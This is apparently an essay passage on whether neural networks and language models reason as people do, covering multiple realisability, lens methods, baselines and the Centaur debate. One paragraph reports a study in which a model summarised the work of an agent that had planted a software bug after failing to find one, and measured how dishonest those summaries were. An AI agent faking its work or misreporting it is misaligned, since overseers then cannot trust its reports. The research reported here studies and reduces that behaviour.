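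Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and keep the same time, one with clockwork inside and the other with a chip. Opening one clock doesn't show how the other works, and someone who assumed that the same behaviour meant the same mechanism might wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

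A network and a person might likewise both infer, but by different means. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defines inference as a transition between representations that one can judge rational or irrational, in the context of information relevant to an organism. This definition doesn't require consciousness or language, and it may cover some artificial systems. Even if it covers language models, they may not infer as people do.

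Guest and Martin formalise an argument they find in much research that uses networks to explain the brain: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do; this model correlates; so it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false because different mechanisms can produce the same results (multiple realisability). Researchers can defend only the reverse premise, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. If they then use a correlation to conclude that the model does what humans do, they commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

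Researchers also treat failures differently from successes. A network may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone changes the pixels in a way no person would notice. Guest and Martin observe that researchers then tend to say the network needs different training or design, and seldom conclude that it is unlike human vision altogether. The premise Guest and Martin defend implies that a clear mismatch should be stronger evidence than a match, if the model and the people did the same task and the measurements are sound.

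### How errors and interventions narrow the options

A match can still be evidence. Scientists often infer the best explanation of what they observe, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that this has the same logical form as the fallacy. It works only when there are several good explanations to compare. The strength of the evidence then depends on how likely the match would be if the processes were different:

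$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

Suppose the probability that a model and people share a process starts at 20%, and both answer "Austin", as almost any system that knows the facts would. If the chance of this match is 95% with a shared process and 90% with different ones, the match raises the probability of a shared process only to 21%. Now suppose both instead make the same odd error, which has a 60% chance with a shared process and a 10% chance with different ones. This match raises the probability from 20% to 60%. But if common phrases in text would push most models towards that error, its chance with different processes might be 50% instead of 10%, and the probability of a shared process would then rise only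 to 23%.

Shared errors are therefore useful evidence when other processes wouldn't produce them. Shah and colleagues warn that a model can fit human data well overall and still fail on the few conditions that an experiment was designed to test. For example, in 90 of 100 prediction problems like Murphy and Ross's, the best answer might be the same whether one considers one child's drawings or both children's. A model that always considers both children could agree with people on those 90 problems and disagree on the other ten. It would score 90% for agreement, even though its process differs from most people's in the way the experiment was meant to detect.

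Interventions further narrow the strategies the network could be using. Direct lookup can't explain why the model answers "6" after researchers replace "spider" with "ant", so this result nearly rules out that strategy for that prompt. To compare the network with people, researchers also need evidence about the human process. They can get it by changing the same detail of a problem for both, as Chen and colleagues did for people when they altered only the less likely category.

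An intervention can also test what causes the resemblance. If a model tends to be wrong about the same capitals as people, researchers could remove the component they think causes those errors and check whether the pattern disappears. A general drop in accuracy would show only that the model needs the component.

### Answers that may come from human text

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistakes. If a model says that Chicago is the capital of Illinois, it may be repeating a common error without going through the process that leads people to make it. Well-known psychology puzzles also appear in print, often with a discussion of the usual wrong answer.

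Centaur is an extreme case. Binz and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million decisions people made in psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that such training makes the model more likely to reproduce human results, so matching them is poor evidence that it uses humanlike mechanisms.

The objection is weaker against findings from hidden layers, because text doesn't record what was active in the writer's brain. Networks aren't explicitly trained to represent "Texas" on the way to "Austin", or to reach 21 before 42 in a calculation. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about their layer-by-layer measures, whose apparent similarity to human processing emerged from general training on text or images.

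Still, what a model learns to write can change what its hidden layers represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this with a method called counterfactual reflection training. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to write a reflection on principles such as honesty. They then tested it without asking for reflection. In 27 of the test cases, the model had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and planted one itself. The model's dishonesty score in these cases fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

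Words such as "ethical" and "truth" also became more active in the J-lens before the model wrote anything. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 and left the original model's at 0.25. So training on written reflections had taught the model to represent content that it didn't write but that affected its later behaviour. In the same way, a model trained on many explanations like "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" might learn to represent "Texas" when it answers without explaining.

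The hidden step would still be real in that case, since the model would use "Texas" to reach "Austin", and people also learn to reason partly from other people's explanations. But if models use intermediate answers because people wrote them down, the resemblance is weaker evidence that a reasoning system has to work this way, because models and people aren't independent examples.

### What the lenses measure

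The tuned lens corrects the logit lens's misreadings of early layers, but it learns its translation for each layer by training to match the model's final output. If a state containing "spider" usually leads to a certain answer, the translation can match the output by reading the state as that answer. Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer in this way on questions with an unstated middle step, and they find it less useful than the logit lens for such questions.

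They make this judgement while proposing a rival lens, so an independent comparison would help. Hu and colleagues found broadly similar results with the logit lens and the tuned lens in those of their models that had a tuned lens available. However, they tracked competing final answers, where skipping a middle step does less harm.

The J-lens shows a two-token concept such as "prompt injection" as two separate words, if at all, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form the lens misses. A missing word is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. A count of rival candidates could miss some, because Burkina Faso could be a strong candidate without showing up as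 clearly as France.

Psychologists measure priming as a difference in response time, so even with an accurate reading, a researcher needs some assumption to convert a word's score to milliseconds. Shah and colleagues call this assumption a linking hypothesis, and warn that a good fit under one may vanish under another. As an invented example, suppose "lemon" has a logit of 6 after "lime" and 5 after "tourist". Judged by logits, "lime" primes "lemon". But suppose the only other candidate after "lime" is "juice", with a logit of 8, and the only other candidate after "tourist" is "guide", with a logit of 5. The probability of "lemon" is then 0.12 after "lime" and 0.50 after "tourist", so judged by probability the effect is reversed.

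Someone who treats logits as ACT-R activations also has to shrink them by some factor to get realistic response times. In ACT-R, raising a memory's activation by 1 makes retrieval about 2.7 times as fast. The 21 milliseconds of mediated priming that McNamara and Altarriba found would be about 4% of a 550-millisecond response, which corresponds to a rise in activation of only 0.04 if the whole response is retrieval. Each free choice of scaling factor, layer or measure makes it easier to find a match.

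### Baselines, matched items and new items

Merkx and Frank (2020), in *Human Sentence Processing*, show how carefully models may need to be matched for a fair comparison. They asked whether a transformer predicts human reading better than a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Ready-made models would have differed in size, training text and quality, so they trained their own. The basic versions had about 9.6 million parameters each. All the networks learned from the same 5.9 million sentences, in eight runs with matched random starting points. Merkx and Frank saved each network at ten stages of training, which let them compare the two designs when both predicted words equally well.

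By the end of training, the transformers' surprisal fitted key-press reading times and the N400 better than the recurrent networks' did, but the two didn't differ on gaze times. The transformers' advantage on key-press times disappeared when Merkx and Frank used only the shorter sentences. They conclude that their results challenge the idea that people process sentences recurrently.

Surprisal theory implies that a network's design affects predicted reading difficulty only through the probabilities it gives to words, so two designs that produced the same probabilities would fit human reading data equally well. A transformer's better fit shows that its expectations are closer to those of human readers. The human brain might form similar expectations without anything like attention layers, so surprisal alone can't show that it has them.

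Their early-stage networks show why simple baselines matter. After little training, surprisal measured almost nothing but word frequency, with a correlation above 0.9. People also read common words faster, so anyone who left frequency out of the comparison could mistake this for humanlike processing. Researchers can test an untrained network to see whether the design alone produces a match, and shuffle the layers, as Riccio and Maturo did, to see whether their order matters. Researchers also need to match the items for difficulty and include new ones whose answers the model can't have memorised.

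The direction of an effect can even depend on the baseline. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while ignoring a named concept. The concept appeared in the J-lens more often than when the prompt didn't mention it. They compare this to the "white bear" effect, where people told not to think of something think of it more. But they found that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, so the instruction to ignore the concept may have made it less active than a mention alone would. The comparison with people depends on which baseline is right, and on the wording, because "don't think about" worked less well than "ignore".

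### Prediction and explanation in the Centaur debate

The case for networks as models of human thought is strongest where they predict what people do in situations the networks weren't trained on. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur predicted human behaviour better than Llama 3.1 and existing cognitive models across a range of tasks, including some outside its training data. The model must have learned regularities that carry over from one experiment to another, because copying recorded decisions can't fully explain that result.

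Binz and colleagues have also used Centaur to improve models that people can understand, which works whether or not Centaur thinks like a person. Suppose a simple model of a gambling task predicts 60% of choices and Centaur predicts 75%. The gap shows that the simple model is missing something predictable, so researchers can study the choices that only Centaur predicts correctly and revise the simple model until it predicts almost as well.

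Supporters can also point to logical thinking, which critics have long considered the greatest weakness of neural networks. Psychologists have had some success using explicit operators such as AND, OR and NOT, which apply to any content, to model how people learn rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) argues that language models can also account for this kind of learning. If they can, explicit symbols may not be necessary to explain it.

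On the other side, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They accept that it outperformed specialised models on data from about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, but object that predicting behaviour, however broadly, isn't a theory of the processes behind it. One of them, Christian Lebiere, helped to develop ACT-R, so they have a stake in the older approach, but their objection doesn't depend on ACT-R being right. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* similarly distinguishes models that reproduce a function from models that also share the structure behind it, and uses the term "ascription fallacy" for unwarranted claims that a system has human cognitive mechanisms.

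Because neural networks are flexible, matching human answers is even weaker evidence that they reason as people do. Guest and Martin quote a 1988 warning by the psychologist Dominic Massaro that a single network can simulate results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. If a network would have fitted the data whether people consider one category or several, we can't infer from its success which they do.

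The critics are right that Centaur's predictions don't make it a theory of how people think. Their argument is weaker against studies in which researchers examine a network's internal workings, propose a mechanism and test it by intervention. Such studies can show that the mechanism is enough to produce a humanlike pattern, which gives psychologists a specific hypothesis to test on people. Shah and colleagues say that a match in a single model proves at most that an explanation is possible, and that its explanatory value comes from comparing different designs, training and altered versions.

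### Whether the candidates are spreading activation

Shalev and colleagues compare the several candidates in a network to spreading activation in human memory. The comparison has much in its favour. Related words become active together, to different degrees, without an instruction to search for them. Inhibiting "Dallas" in the attribution graph weakens "Texas" and "say Austin", much as cutting a link in a memory network would. A trained network also gives a numerical prediction for any pair of words, whereas someone must supply the links and their strengths in a hand-built memory network.

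Collins and Loftus's theory requires activation to travel along links between concepts, but "lime" and "lemon" could become active together in a network just because their vectors overlap. The training text could also make a network's associations resemble people's, regardless of the process that retrieves them.

Another difficulty, raised by Hu and colleagues, is that a forward pass may be more like an aggregate over many people than one person's thinking. Suppose six people in ten think only of Chicago when asked for the capital of Illinois, and the other four think only of Springfield. A network that fits the group would give Chicago a probability of 0.6 and Springfield 0.4. It could give the same probabilities if everyone considered both cities but favored Chicago. Several active candidates in a network could therefore reflect disagreement among people who each consider only one.

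Swaps in two-hop questions don't settle the matter either. They show that a middle concept affects the answer when the question calls for it, but spreading activation should occur even without such a question. Mediated priming tests this in people, and researchers could adapt it for networks by having a network read "lion" in a sentence that isn't a question, removing "tiger" from the hidden state, and checking whether "stripes" becomes less active. As a control, they could remove another associate of "lion", such as "Africa", that was equally active but isn't associated with "stripes".

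New associations would make the test stricter. Researchers could choose unrelated words that are single tokens, teach people and a network to pair "anchor" with "violin" and, separately, "violin" with "pepper", and check that both had learned the pairs. Untaught pairs of equally common words would provide the baseline. If the theory is right, "anchor" should then make "pepper" more active, and removing "violin" from the network should undo this. Networks are so poor at combining facts they learned separately that "pepper" may not become more active at all. If people still recognise "pepper" faster after "anchor", they and the network differ in the process the theory describes, even if they respond similarly to "lion" and "tiger".
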